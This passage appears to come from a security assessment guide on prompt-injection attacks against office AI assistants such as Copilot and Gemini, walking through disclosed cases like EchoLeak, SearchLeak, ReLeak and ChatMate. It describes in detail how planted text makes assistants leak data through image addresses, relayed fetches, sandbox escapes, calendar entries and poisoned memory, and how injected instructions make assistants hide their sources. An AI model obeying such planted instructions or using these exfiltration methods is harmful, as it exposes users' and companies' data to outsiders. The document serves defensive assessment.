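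The assurance holds against a curious colleague. If someone in marketing asks Copilot for the board's minutes and has no access to them, the search leaves the minutes out, however the request is worded. Delegated permission also avoids the mistake in Hardy's compiler, where the system checked the program's rights instead of the customer's, so an employee can't use Copilot to gain rights they don't have. But if an old group membership still gives the colleague access to a file of salaries, Copilot can show them the salaries without breaking the assurance.

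When an attacker injects instructions into an assistant, the system still checks the employee's access rights. The access token identifies the application and the employee but doesn't record where the request came from, so a search prompted by a stranger's email gets the same result from the check as one the employee asked for. Multi-factor authentication, where users confirm their identity in a second way, also applies to Copilot, but the employee has already completed it by the time the attack begins.

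Microsoft's security documentation says that in a prompt injection attack the attacker can reach only the data that the user can reach, and presents this as a way of containing the damage. The limit does help, because without it a single hijacked assistant could read the entire company's files. But it doesn't protect the data that the user can reach, and a finance director can reach a great deal. An attacker who sends the same email to many people can also combine what several assistants are able to read.

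Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the business version of Copilot. When the victim clicked a link containing a prompt, Copilot searched the victim's data as though they had typed the prompt themselves. Varonis says the attacker "effectively inherits the victim's access", including to salary information and acquisition plans. Its worked example extracted only the title of an email. Varonis inferred the rest from what Copilot had permission to read, which is sound given how delegated permission works. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and has patched it.

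### CoSnitch

A second attack from Varonis, described in *CoSnitch* (2026), shows the same weakness in accounts connected to Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. Users can connect it to Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive. Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026.

The attack began with a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site that contained a prompt and a setting that made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded. A signed-in user who clicked the link didn't have to type or confirm anything, and closing the page straight away didn't stop the request. Copilot treated the attacker's prompt as the user's question and searched the connected accounts. In one test it retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. It could then send what it found to an outside server. Another part of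 the attack used a web page to plant false entries in the assistant's memory.

Gmail enforced its permissions correctly. The user had agreed to let Copilot read their mail, Copilot had a valid token, and the request was within the token's scope. Varonis says this was not a flaw in Gmail or OAuth. The system depended on every request to a connected account starting with the user, but the link let an attacker start one. Gmail could not detect this, because a search for "password" looks the same whoever starts it.

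Microsoft could fix this more easily than an injection hidden in an email, since it controls what happens when someone opens a Copilot link. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. A fix like this blocks one way of starting a request, but it doesn't reduce what an attacker who finds another way can get from a connected mailbox.

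Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity 8.8 out of 10, and Varonis found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. The attacker could act only through Copilot and within the permissions of its connectors, so the United Nations University goes a little too far when it compares the effect of a single click to an account takeover. The comparison is fairer if the mailbox contains passwords or reset links, as it did in Varonis' tests.

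Microsoft told the news site Dark Reading that the attack didn't affect enterprise customers, according to Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026). Waxell accepts this but points out that employees forward work mail to personal inboxes and keep work documents in personal storage. An assistant that the company didn't choose, with connectors its administrators can't see, can then reach company data. An assessor who examines only the licensed version of Copilot will miss this exposure, so it's worth asking employees which personal assistants they use and what they have connected to them.

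## Finding the routes by which data can leave

A hijacked assistant that has found the merger price still has to get it to the stranger. An exfiltration route is any path by which data the assistant has read can reach an outsider. Email is the obvious route, but most attacks that researchers have disclosed used an ordinary request for a web address.

### How a web address carries data

When a browser loads a picture, it contacts the server named in the first part of the picture's address and requests whatever the rest of the address specifies. Servers usually log these requests. If the stranger's instructions make the assistant write an address that begins with the name of the stranger's server and ends with the merger price, any program that fetches the address sends the price to that server, even if there is no picture there. The stranger can then read the price in the log, while the employee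 sees at most a broken image.

A single web address can hold a price, a password or a paragraph of an email. The assistant can split a longer text across several addresses.

Some program also has to fetch the address. The browser fetches a link only when the employee clicks it, but it fetches an image as soon as the answer appears. Browsers load fonts in the same way, which is how a preview page leaked an email in the Copirate 365 demonstration. Other software fetches addresses too, such as a chat service that builds a preview of a shared link. For each feature of an assistant, the assessor needs to know which program makes the requests and how much of the address the model controls.

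### The browser's list of permitted sources

A website can send a content security policy with each page, listing the sources from which the browser may load images, scripts and other content. If Copilot's page permits images only from certain Microsoft sites, the browser won't contact the stranger's server to load an image. The policy doesn't block links that the employee clicks, because the browser then leaves the page.

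The policy also has no effect on requests made by other computers. Many web services fetch addresses on request, such as a chat service building a preview or an image search engine analysing a picture. These are called server-side fetches because the service's server, not the user's browser, makes the request.

An attacker can get around a list of permitted image sources if even one service on it will fetch other addresses on request. The hijacked assistant writes an image address on that service and includes in it a second address, on the attacker's server, that contains the stolen data, such as a merger price. The browser checks only where its own request is going, finds the service on the list and sends the request. The service then fetches the second address from its own machines, which delivers the data to the attacker. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery.

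### EchoLeak

Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the team got past Microsoft's controls one after another. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later case study of the attack, written at George Washington University.

The attack began with a long email, which the team divided into many sections to make Copilot's search more likely to select it. They presented each section as a guide to a different subject, such as staff onboarding or leave, and repeated the same instructions in each. Search systems often split long messages into passages, so one email could match many different questions.

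Microsoft's first control was a filter that looks for injected instructions before the model reads them. It let through the team's email, in which the instructions were worded as if for the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI.

The second control removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. The model formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that normally puts a link's address straight after its text. A writer can also put the address elsewhere and refer to it by a label. The control didn't detect links written this second way, but the software that displayed the answer still turned them into working links. The team now had an attack that needed one click from the user.

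Images can use the same labelled form, so the team next had Copilot add an image to its answer for the browser to fetch automatically. The content security policy blocked the request because the attacker's server wasn't on the policy's list of allowed servers.

The list itself was the last obstacle. The version Ravia published has 29 different entries, and 11 of them cover every site under a domain. One covers all of SharePoint Online, where an attacker can set up a site. The team found a SharePoint function that would fetch an outside address, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams function did the same without an invitation, which made EchoLeak a zero-click attack.

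The email also told its supposed recipient never to mention it, citing compliance. Copilot then left the email out of its listed sources, so the employee saw no sign that an outsider's message had shaped the answer. According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the earlier conversation and the files Copilot had retrieved.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published its findings in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its type. It targeted a real product, but Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral also call the patches emergency ones, although by their own timeline the fix came about four months after the report.

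As far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. All the controls that failed were Microsoft's, and customers could not inspect or adjust them. Microsoft's rule for keeping outside email out of Copilot's answers would have excluded this message, but it was not available, even in preview, until about a year after the fix.

### SearchLeak

SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed in June 2026, is a separate flaw from EchoLeak, despite its similar name and final step. The attack starts when the victim clicks a link to Microsoft's own site that loads a prompt, so it doesn't depend on a search selecting an email. Varonis points out that ordinary anti-phishing tools don't block such a link, because the domain is genuine.

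Microsoft tried to stop images in Copilot's answers from loading by wrapping the output in a block that the browser displays as plain text, so that code for an image would appear as code. But Copilot shows an answer bit by bit while the model is still writing, and the wrapping was added only at the end. Until then, the browser treated the code as a real image and requested it. The wrapping then changed what the user saw, but the request had already sent the data out.

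The request went to Bing, a permitted source. Bing's image search fetches a picture from a supplied address to analyse it, so it relayed the data as Teams had in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list that Ravia published a year earlier.

Varonis says the attack needed all three weaknesses. Without the prompt-loading link, the attacker couldn't have put the image code into the answer. Cleaning the output in time would have made the code harmless, and without Bing, the browser would have blocked the request.

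Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* labels SearchLeak critical but scores it 6.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US National Vulnerability Database lists a score of 7.5. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, Microsoft counted the victim's click as a mitigating factor, while the database's score assumes that the attack needs no action from the user.

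That one judgement accounts for the whole difference. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's full rating: an easy attack over the network, no account needed, a high loss of confidentiality and no effect on integrity or availability. For a flaw like this, CVSS adds an impact part to an exploitability part and rounds the sum up to one decimal place:

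- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × u

The factor u is 0.62 if the user has to do something and 0.85 if not. The sums are about 6.43 and 7.48, which round up to 6.5 and 7.5.

Microsoft's score fits the attack better, since Varonis' version needs a click. Neither score helps much in deciding which employees to protect first, because the base formula doesn't account for how much the victim's account can open. SearchLeak scores the same against a trainee as against a finance director. Microsoft's record lists no exploitation, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* confirms that Microsoft made the fix on its own side.

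Varonis had used the same kind of link in an earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot, called Reprompt. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that Copilot's safeguards against data leaks applied only to the first request, so the attackers' prompt asked Copilot to do everything twice. Copilot then collected further instructions from the attacker's server, so nobody could tell from the link what data the attack would take. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too, and it didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

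### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the EchoLeak team became Cato AI Labs. In 2026 the team tested Copilot again, using AI agents that wrote attacks, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Simonovich published the results as ReLeak on 3 December.

Copilot's injection defences had changed since EchoLeak, but the wording of an email could still defeat them. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes Cato saying that Copilot rejected a direct instruction, then followed one "presented as a routine business requirement". The three attack chains differ mainly in how the data gets out.

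**Images.** Copilot put the data into the address of an image in its answer, the browser requested the image through Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed a click. TechRadar names Teams as the relay, but Antipov and Infosecurity Magazine both say it was Bing. TechRadar also suggests that Microsoft introduced its content security policy in response to EchoLeak, whereas Ravia's team had to get around one. Microsoft patched this chain on 15 November 2026.

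**Generated files.** The researchers made Copilot create a document containing an address with the stolen data in it. When the file was in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's background software processed it and fetched the address. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. According to Antipov, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Microsoft patched this attack chain on 11 November.

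The second chain is harder for a customer to notice than the first. The answer on the screen can look normal, and the browser's list doesn't apply because no browser makes the request. The company's firewall doesn't detect the transfer either, since the data travels from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's without crossing the company's network.

**The code sandbox.** Copilot can write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, in a sandbox meant to isolate the code from other systems. Microsoft said in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. According to TechRadar, settings inside it routed programs' traffic through an intermediary. The researchers instructed Copilot to remove those settings, and the code could then connect directly to the internet. Microsoft patched this on 17 September.

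The sandbox flaw has a CVSS score of 8.6, which Antipov says was revised from 7.4. He gives no reason for the change. For a flaw whose effects reach beyond the vulnerable component, the score would rise by exactly this much if the scorers first assumed that the attack needed the user to act and then decided otherwise. So this may be the same disagreement as with SearchLeak.

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the sandbox fix took between four and just over seven weeks, and the fix for the image chain about three months or a little more. Each chain worked by itself, and the researchers didn't demonstrate all three together. Agents that companies build with Agent Builder or Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affected them.

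### ChatMate, a second sandbox failure

The security firm Rubrik had already broken out of Copilot's code sandbox by a different method. In its ChatMate attack, the victim uploads a document with hidden instructions that make Copilot run code, which escapes the sandbox and opens a two-way channel to the attacker. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* describes a demonstration in which the attacker typed requests for passwords and meeting summaries, and the victim's Copilot answered them. The victim saw only a harmless reply about the document.

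The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine it ran on did. A flaw in the Azure software that runs such sandboxes let code inside it reach that machine. Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in April. Rubrik's researcher Ori Lahav said the sandbox exposed more to attack than its function required.

In ReLeak, the code could change the settings that were supposed to restrict it, whereas in ChatMate the restriction worked inside the sandbox but did not apply outside it. When a vendor says that its sandbox has no network access, an assessor should ask what enforces this and whether the host machine has access.

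### Routes with no address in the answer

Some routes need neither an image nor a link. Gülen (2026), in *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors*, reports an attack on Gemini by the security firm Miggo. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised a particular day's meetings, including private ones, wrote the summary into the description of a new event, and gave the user a harmless reply.

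The attacker might be able to read the summary by opening the new calendar event, because many companies let an event's participants read its description. If outsiders can't see the event, the summary stays inside the company. Google's separate model for detecting malicious prompts let these instructions through because they looked safe. Google has since added protections.

Checking web addresses can't stop this route, since the data stays in Google Calendar until the attacker reads it there. Any place where the assistant can write and an outsider can read, such as a document shared with a supplier or a chat channel with guests, has the same weakness. The assessor can find these places by going back through the inventory of entry points and checking where outsiders can read what the assistant writes, because many services that let outsiders leave text for the assistant also let them read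 its output.

In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT, the outgoing request came from the provider's own servers. As with ReLeak's generated files, a content security policy on the user's page does not affect such a request, and the user's company cannot block it with its own network equipment. A company that connects ChatGPT to its employees' mail has to rely on the provider's controls over what those servers fetch.

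The Hacker News describes a variant called ZombieAgent, which leaks data one character at a time. The attacker supplies a ready-made list of addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. To leak a password, ChatGPT fetches the matching addresses in order, and the attacker reads the password from the sequence of requests. None of the addresses contains private data, so a filter that checks outgoing addresses for passwords or long strings would flag none of them.

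### What the remedies close

The simplest remedy is to display no remote content in answers. If the app shows no images from other servers and turns links into plain text, none of the image attacks above work. The app can still show pictures that come with the answer. Users lose some convenience, mainly clickable links to the web pages an answer is based on. A vendor might keep links to the company's own files, but EchoLeak shows the risk of exempting whole domains that belong to trusted services.

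When the app does display content, Varonis recommends cleaning it as the browser displays it, not afterwards. The software therefore has to check each piece of an answer before the browser receives it, which may delay the text slightly. EchoLeak suggests that the checking software should also interpret Markdown exactly as the display software does, because a filter that recognizes only some of the ways to write a link will miss the others.

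Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also began stripping labelled links and embedded images from outside content. This removes a convenient template for the attacker, but it can't be enough by itself, because a model can build an address from a plain-language description.

Varonis also advises reviewing every permitted domain that fetches web addresses supplied by others. Only the vendor can do this for Copilot or Gemini, but a company that builds its own assistant can review its own list. Permitting only the exact addresses the page needs is safer than permitting a whole domain that hosts dozens of services.

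Another approach is to fetch only addresses that a web crawler with no access to the user's data has already seen. The crawler won't have seen an address that the assistant has just composed from the merger price. This rule also helps against relays, because the complete address is new even if it begins with the name of a trusted service. But the crawler won't have seen links to a company's own files either, so the rule needs exceptions, and each exception may contain a relay.

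ZombieAgent's method shows another limit of that rule. An attacker could publish 37 pages, one for each letter, each digit and the space, and wait for a crawler to record them. Every address would then pass the check, and each fetch would reveal one character, or about 5.2 bits (log₂ 37). With 50,653 pages (37³), each fetch could reveal three characters, so a 15-character password would need five fetches. Limiting the number of fetches per answer would slow the leak but wouldn't stop a short secret from getting out.

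The table compares the three remedies by the routes they affect, assuming that the vendor has implemented each one correctly.

| Route | No remote content in answers | Fetching only public addresses | No network access for the code sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link that the user clicks | Closes it if links become plain text | Narrows it if the rule covers clicks | No effect |
| Image relayed by a permitted service | Closes it | Narrows it | No effect |
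| Address in a generated file | No effect unless the rule covers files | Narrows it if background software follows the rule | No effect |
| Request by code in the sandbox | No effect | No effect, because the code connects directly | Closes it |
| Request by a tool on the provider's servers | No effect | Narrows it | No effect |
| Calendar entry that an outsider can read | No effect | No effect | No effect |

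An assessor can check some of these cells with harmless data by setting up a web server, asking the assistant to include an image from it in an answer or a generated document, and watching the server log for requests. Because of the delays in ReLeak, it makes sense to keep watching for at least 15 minutes after the conversation ends. If no request arrives, the test shows only that this version of the route is closed. A direct test of EchoLeak's image would also have produced no request, because the attack needed the Teams relay.

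### Patching one route at a time

Microsoft fixed every Copilot flaw described here, and there are no known victims of EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak. The fixes also made attacks take more work. EchoLeak had to bypass several controls in a row, and a criminal who wanted to repeat it today would have to find new ways past them.

Stopping SearchLeak didn't keep Bing from carrying stolen data to an outsider. The attack depended on three weaknesses, so Microsoft could stop it by removing any one of them. Microsoft's record for the flaw dates from 4 June 2026, and less than three months later Cato had reported an attack that used a similar Bing relay, with an email in place of the link. The fix for SearchLeak may have left the original relay open, or Cato may have found another one in the same service.

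New features also create routes that earlier fixes weren't designed to cover. ReLeak's second and third chains used Copilot's ability to create files and run code. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato and Varonis both sell security products and have an interest in alarming findings, but Microsoft's patches confirm that the flaws were real. The number of disclosures partly reflects where researchers choose to look, so it doesn't show that Copilot is worse than Gemini. AI agents did much of the searching for ReLeak, and attackers can use them as well.

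An assessor should still check that each known route is closed and switch off features nobody needs, because each closed route slows an attacker down. But when estimating the blast radius, it's safer to assume that at least one route is open and that anything a hijacked assistant can read could get out.

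## Listing what the assistant can send, change and remember

Even with every exfiltration route closed, an attacker who hijacks the assistant could still do anything the assistant can do inside the organisation, such as change a figure in a forecast or send a colleague a false message. The assessor therefore also needs a list of the actions the assistant can take.

### Ten actions and three questions

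The vendor's list of tools and each connector's permissions show which actions an assistant can take. For each action, the assessor asks whom it affects, whether anyone can undo it and whether the user would notice. The answers below are judgements about a typical office suite, and local settings such as version history can change them.

| Action | Whom it affects | Can someone undo it? | Would the user notice? |
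|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a message | The user, until someone sends it | Yes, by deleting the draft | Probably, if they read it before sending |
| Send a message | The recipients, and the organisation whose name is on it | Not reliably, once an outsider has received it | Only in the sent folder, or when somebody answers |
| Reply in a thread | Everyone in the thread, who already trust it | Not reliably, once an outsider has received it | Fairly soon, if the thread is active |
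| Share a file | Everyone whose information is in it | The access, but not copies people have made | Rarely, because the file looks the same |
| Edit a file | Everyone who relies on it | Usually, if the suite keeps earlier versions | Not if only one figure changes |
| Delete an item | The user and anyone who shares the item | Usually, for a limited time | Only when they look for it |
| Create a mail rule | The user and everyone who writes to them | The rule, but not messages it has forwarded | Unlikely, because it runs in the background |
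| Book a meeting | The people invited | Yes, but they have already received the text | Probably, in the calendar |
| Run a workflow | Anyone its steps reach | Depends on the steps | Unlikely, if it runs on a schedule |
| Write to memory | The user, in every later conversation | The entry, but not answers already used | Only if they see a small notice |

Someone has to notice a change before the chance to undo it runs out. If the suite keeps deleted files for 30 days and an employee opens a folder once a quarter, a deletion there may well be permanent. Reversing a change also doesn't reverse what people did because of it. An employee can restore a deleted calendar entry in seconds but may already have missed the meeting.

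Mail rules are easy to overlook, but a rule that moves the bank's messages to an archive folder keeps working without the assistant after the conversation ends. Gmail's scopes for drafts also allow sending, so a company that relies on drafting because it seems the safest of the ten actions should check what the assistant's permission allows.

### Fourteen scenarios for Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tried to rate harms of this kind for three assistants: Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. An attacker needed only the victim's email address. The attacker put the instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject of an email or the name of a shared document, and they reached Gemini when the victim asked an ordinary question about the week's events or recent mail.

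Gemini used a central model to plan the work and several agents to carry it out, each with tools for one service, such as Calendar or Google Home. Google had barred the agents from starting one another and kept their contexts separate. But the calendar agent included the invitation's title in its answer to the central model, which could start any agent. In several demonstrations, the injected instructions also told Gemini to wait for the user's next remark before acting.

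The researchers sorted 14 scenarios into five threat classes:

| Threat class | What the attacker uses | Scenarios, with the original risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation | Phishing (very high), offensive output (high), spam (medium) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Gemini's saved notes about the user | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Other tools of the agent that read the planted text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
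| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Another app on an Android phone | Filming the user through Zoom (critical), stealing emails (critical), a worm (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), locating the user (high), downloading a file (medium) |

The researchers carried out eleven of these as new, working attacks on their own accounts. They argued from those results that phishing and a worm would also work, and relied on an earlier demonstration by Rehberger for disinformation. Some of the working attacks did less than their labels suggest. The email theft, for example, leaked a subject line.

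Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but by their individual scores it is 10 out of 14, or 71%. The 73% may come from counting the Zoom attack twice, since their table lists it once for an invitation and once for an email, which would make it 11 out of 15.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google calls the techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' videos. It still added defences, including wider use of confirmation prompts, stricter handling of suspicious links and a filter for injected instructions. Google says these defences held when it reran the original attacks with many variations.

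### How the scores work

The researchers adapted their method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where 3 means the conditions that make an attack easiest. Impact is the highest rating on four scales: financial, operational, safety and privacy. A matrix combines likelihood and impact into a risk score.

In the calendar scenario, a user asked Gemini to read out the week's events, and Gemini deleted one at random. The researchers' criteria give these scores:

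| Factor | Original score | Score with the proposed protections |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3: a laptop | 1: a cluster of specialised processors |
| Expertise | 2: a computing graduate | 1: a specialist with a doctorate in AI |
| Window of opportunity | 3: any time | 3: any time |
| Knowledge | 2: the user's email address | 0: how the protections work |
| Preparation | 3: less than a day | 0: several months |
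| User interaction | 2: a frequent request | 2: a frequent request |
| Average | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 | 7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17 |
| Likelihood | Very likely (2.4 or more) | Unlikely (0.6 to below 1.2) |
| Impact | Minor, as the user can easily reschedule | Minor |
| **Risk** | **Medium** | **Very low** |

All these scores are the researchers' judgements. None of the six factors measures how often an attack succeeded, so "very likely" means that the attack is easy to attempt.

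The lower scores are the researchers' ratings for an assistant with a set of protections they proposed, not results from a new test of Gemini after Google's fixes. The proposed protections, which only partly overlap with Google's, include separating the agents' contexts, limiting how many tools can run in a row, and comparing what the assistant does with and without the outside data. With all of them in place, the researchers rate six scenarios as medium, four as low and four as very low.

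Those results are also sensitive to small changes. One more point on any factor would raise the average from 1.17 to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and return the risk of email theft from medium to high. An extra point for expertise or preparation is plausible, because the ReLeak team has since used AI agents to write and refine its attacks on Copilot.

An office would also need different impact scales. The researchers designed theirs for a private individual, for whom a loss of more than $10,000 is critical and a deleted meeting is a minor nuisance. Losing $10,000 might matter little to a company, but a deleted meeting could do it serious harm if its lawyers missed the final meeting on a merger as a result. The method is still useful to an assessor who replaces these scales with the organisation's own and records the reason for each score.

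### False answers

Disinformation has the lowest original score of the 14 scenarios. The researchers treat it mainly as something that might upset the reader. They rate the impact as minor in the text but negligible in the table. A minor impact would have made the risk medium. Both ratings are too low for an office, where people make decisions based on what the assistant tells them.

Suppose an accounts clerk asks Copilot which bank account a supplier uses. An outsider has emailed a false account number, with instructions for Copilot to present it as confirmed. Copilot gives the clerk that number, and the clerk pays the attacker. Copilot has only searched and answered, and no data has left the company. A confirmation prompt for Copilot's actions wouldn't help, because the clerk makes the payment in another program.

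Fraudsters already send emails like this directly to clerks. A clerk who reads the email can notice an odd address or an unusual tone, but a short answer from Copilot shows neither. The EchoLeak team also showed that instructions can keep the attacker's email out of the listed sources. The payment case is invented, but the experiment with on-topic attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna suggests that a model may accept a change of content even when it rejects an unrelated command. To check a payment, the clerk can call the supplier on a number the company already had.

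False summaries and altered figures can spread beyond the original answer. An employee who gets a false merger price from Copilot may paste it into a board paper, where other people's assistants can retrieve it. A rule that keeps external email out of Copilot's answers doesn't apply to the board paper, because it is an internal document written by a colleague.

### Instructions that stay in memory

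A false answer affects one conversation unless the instructions that caused it survive. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways they can survive. With retrieval-dependent persistence, the planted text stays in an email or document and takes effect whenever a search retrieves it. With retrieval-independent persistence, the text is stored in the assistant's memory, which the software adds to later conversations whatever the user asks, so the attacker no longer has to guess the question.

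Copirate 365 shows how memory can extend an attack into later conversations. After Copilot summarized an uploaded document containing the attacker's instruction, the user answered the question at the end of the summary, and Copilot saved the instruction to memory as the user's own preference. In later conversations, Copilot added any password the user typed to the address of a font on an outside server, and the browser sent the password there when it requested the font.

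The delay made the attack more reliable. Embrace The Red explains that instructions that take effect at a later turn can sometimes bypass guardrails, and even security controls that check whether the user meant to start an action. Microsoft (2026) says an assistant treats injected memories as legitimate user preferences, so marking documents as untrusted wouldn't help once the instruction is in memory.

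The audit log had no entry, so the only clue was a line in small type telling the user that Copilot had updated its memory. Embrace The Red also got Copilot to delete memories, which an attacker could do to remove evidence of an attack.

Microsoft fixed the two halves of the attack separately and assigned the issues CVE-2026-24299. Rehberger reported the preview-page leak on 16 October 2025 and sent Microsoft the complete persistent attack on 19 November. Microsoft reported the persistent attack as fixed on 6 December but didn't finish closing the leak route until 5 March 2026, so other injections could still have used that route for about three months. According to Embrace The Red, the memory fix probably consists of more model training and input filtering, which would make a false memory less likely but wouldn't rule one out.

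Copirate 365 was a demonstration, but companies have tried to plant memories in real users' assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links that appeared in email traffic. Many of the prompts were behind website buttons that offered an AI summary. Clicking one also sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were all legitimate businesses promoting themselves, and how well the prompts worked varied by assistant. Microsoft did not count the users whose assistants stored the prompts, so its figures don't measure how often the attempts succeed.

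In Microsoft's hypothetical example of serious harm, a finance chief clicks a summary button that contains a hidden instruction. Weeks later, an AI assistant strongly recommends the supplier named in that instruction, and the company commits millions to a contract with that supplier. Microsoft 365 Copilot users can find their saved memories under "Personalization" in the chat settings, where they can delete individual entries or turn the feature off. Few people are likely to check there after an answer that seems reasonable.

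### The stages of a longer attack

Brodt and colleagues use "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware. They divide a promptware attack into seven stages:

1. **Initial access:** the planted text enters the model's context.
2. **Privilege escalation:** its wording gets the model to do something it would normally refuse.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the model looks for data and tools that the attack can use.
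4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive in mail, files or memory.
5. **Command and control:** the assistant fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack reaches other agents, apps or users.
7. **Actions on objective:** the attacker gets the result they wanted, such as stolen data or a payment.

Attackers can skip or combine stages. Copirate 365, for instance, needed neither command and control nor other users. An assessor can use the stages to see what each listed action would add to an attack. Writing to memory or creating a workflow can provide persistence, while replying and sharing can provide lateral movement. An assistant without those actions is just as easy to inject, but the attacker can do less with it.

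Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The longest covered five of the seven stages. Their table shows 22 that covered at least four, but their abstract gives 21 and their introduction gives 15, which is the table's figure for 2025–2026 alone. The share covering at least four stages rose from 0 of 3 in 2023 to 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025–2026.

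These numbers describe a selection of prominent cases, most of them researchers' demonstrations, so they don't show how often criminals attack. Some of the cases caused real losses. In November 2024, someone got an AI agent to transfer $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled by writing to the agent directly, so the attack wasn't an indirect prompt injection.

### Spread from one user to others

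A worm is a program that copies itself from one system to the next. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) showed that text in an email could spread between AI assistants in a similar way. The paper's worm, Morris II, targeted assistants that store incoming mail and retrieve it when they write new messages. The planted text contained instructions to copy it into the next message and add private information from the user's mail. The recipient's assistant then stored that message and could spread the text again.

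*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later review, reports that the test used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees in a controlled system. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. According to the review, the test showed that the attack was feasible, but nobody had observed such a worm on public email systems.

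That rate roughly predicts when a worm would grow. If an injected assistant writes n messages to different people, and a share s of them use a similar assistant that isn't yet infected, it infects 0.2 × n × s others on average. The worm grows if this number is above one, which takes more than five messages if everyone has such an assistant and more than ten if half do. The rate would probably be lower where people read each draft before sending it, and higher where the assistant sends replies by itself.

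Newer experiments used agent frameworks, the software developers use to build independent agents, rather than office suites. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports worms spreading over several steps in three open-source frameworks, through saved files and messaging channels. In *AgentWorm* (2026), the agent changed a settings file that the framework loaded at the start of every session. The study also found that when a model had to rewrite the instructions in its own words, their meaning degraded, and the worm didn't get as far without the attacker's help.

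The most direct way for a prompt injection to spread in an office suite is through a reply. A hijacked assistant could include an outside attacker's instructions in an answer to a colleague. The message has an internal sender, so it passes the checks that would have blocked the attacker's own email. It may also sound like the employee, because the assistant can imitate the employee's earlier messages.

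Shared files can spread an attack without anyone sending a message. If a hijacked assistant adds the attacker's instructions to a project plan that 40 people use, any of their assistants may retrieve those instructions when asked about the project. The attack can spread this way without copying itself because everyone uses the same file.

A scheduled workflow can keep the process going with no user present. Suppose Copilot Cowork summarises a team's mail every morning and posts the result in a Teams channel, under an approval the team gave when it set the workflow up. If the stranger's email is in that mail, the workflow may read it every day and repeat its instructions in the channel, where other people's assistants can find them. An injected assistant that can create workflows could also set one up. Deleting the stranger's email would then not stop the workflow or remove any copies of the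 instructions from replies, shared files and the channel.

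## Cutting permissions and estimating the damage that remains

Once assessors know what an assistant can read and do, they can start removing access. This rarely makes an injection less likely, but it limits what an attacker gains from one. One lesson Reddy and Gujral draw from EchoLeak is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. For many employees, restricting files that the whole company can open cuts the assistant's access more than any other single step.

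### Company-wide links and grants

SharePoint files usually become open to everyone in the company in one of two ways. An employee creates a link that works for anyone in the company, or a site owner gives access to the built-in group "Everyone except external users". Copilot's search can return a file as soon as the group has access. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) describes a company-wide link as "dormant" until an employee uses it. An assessor with little time should therefore check the group's access first.

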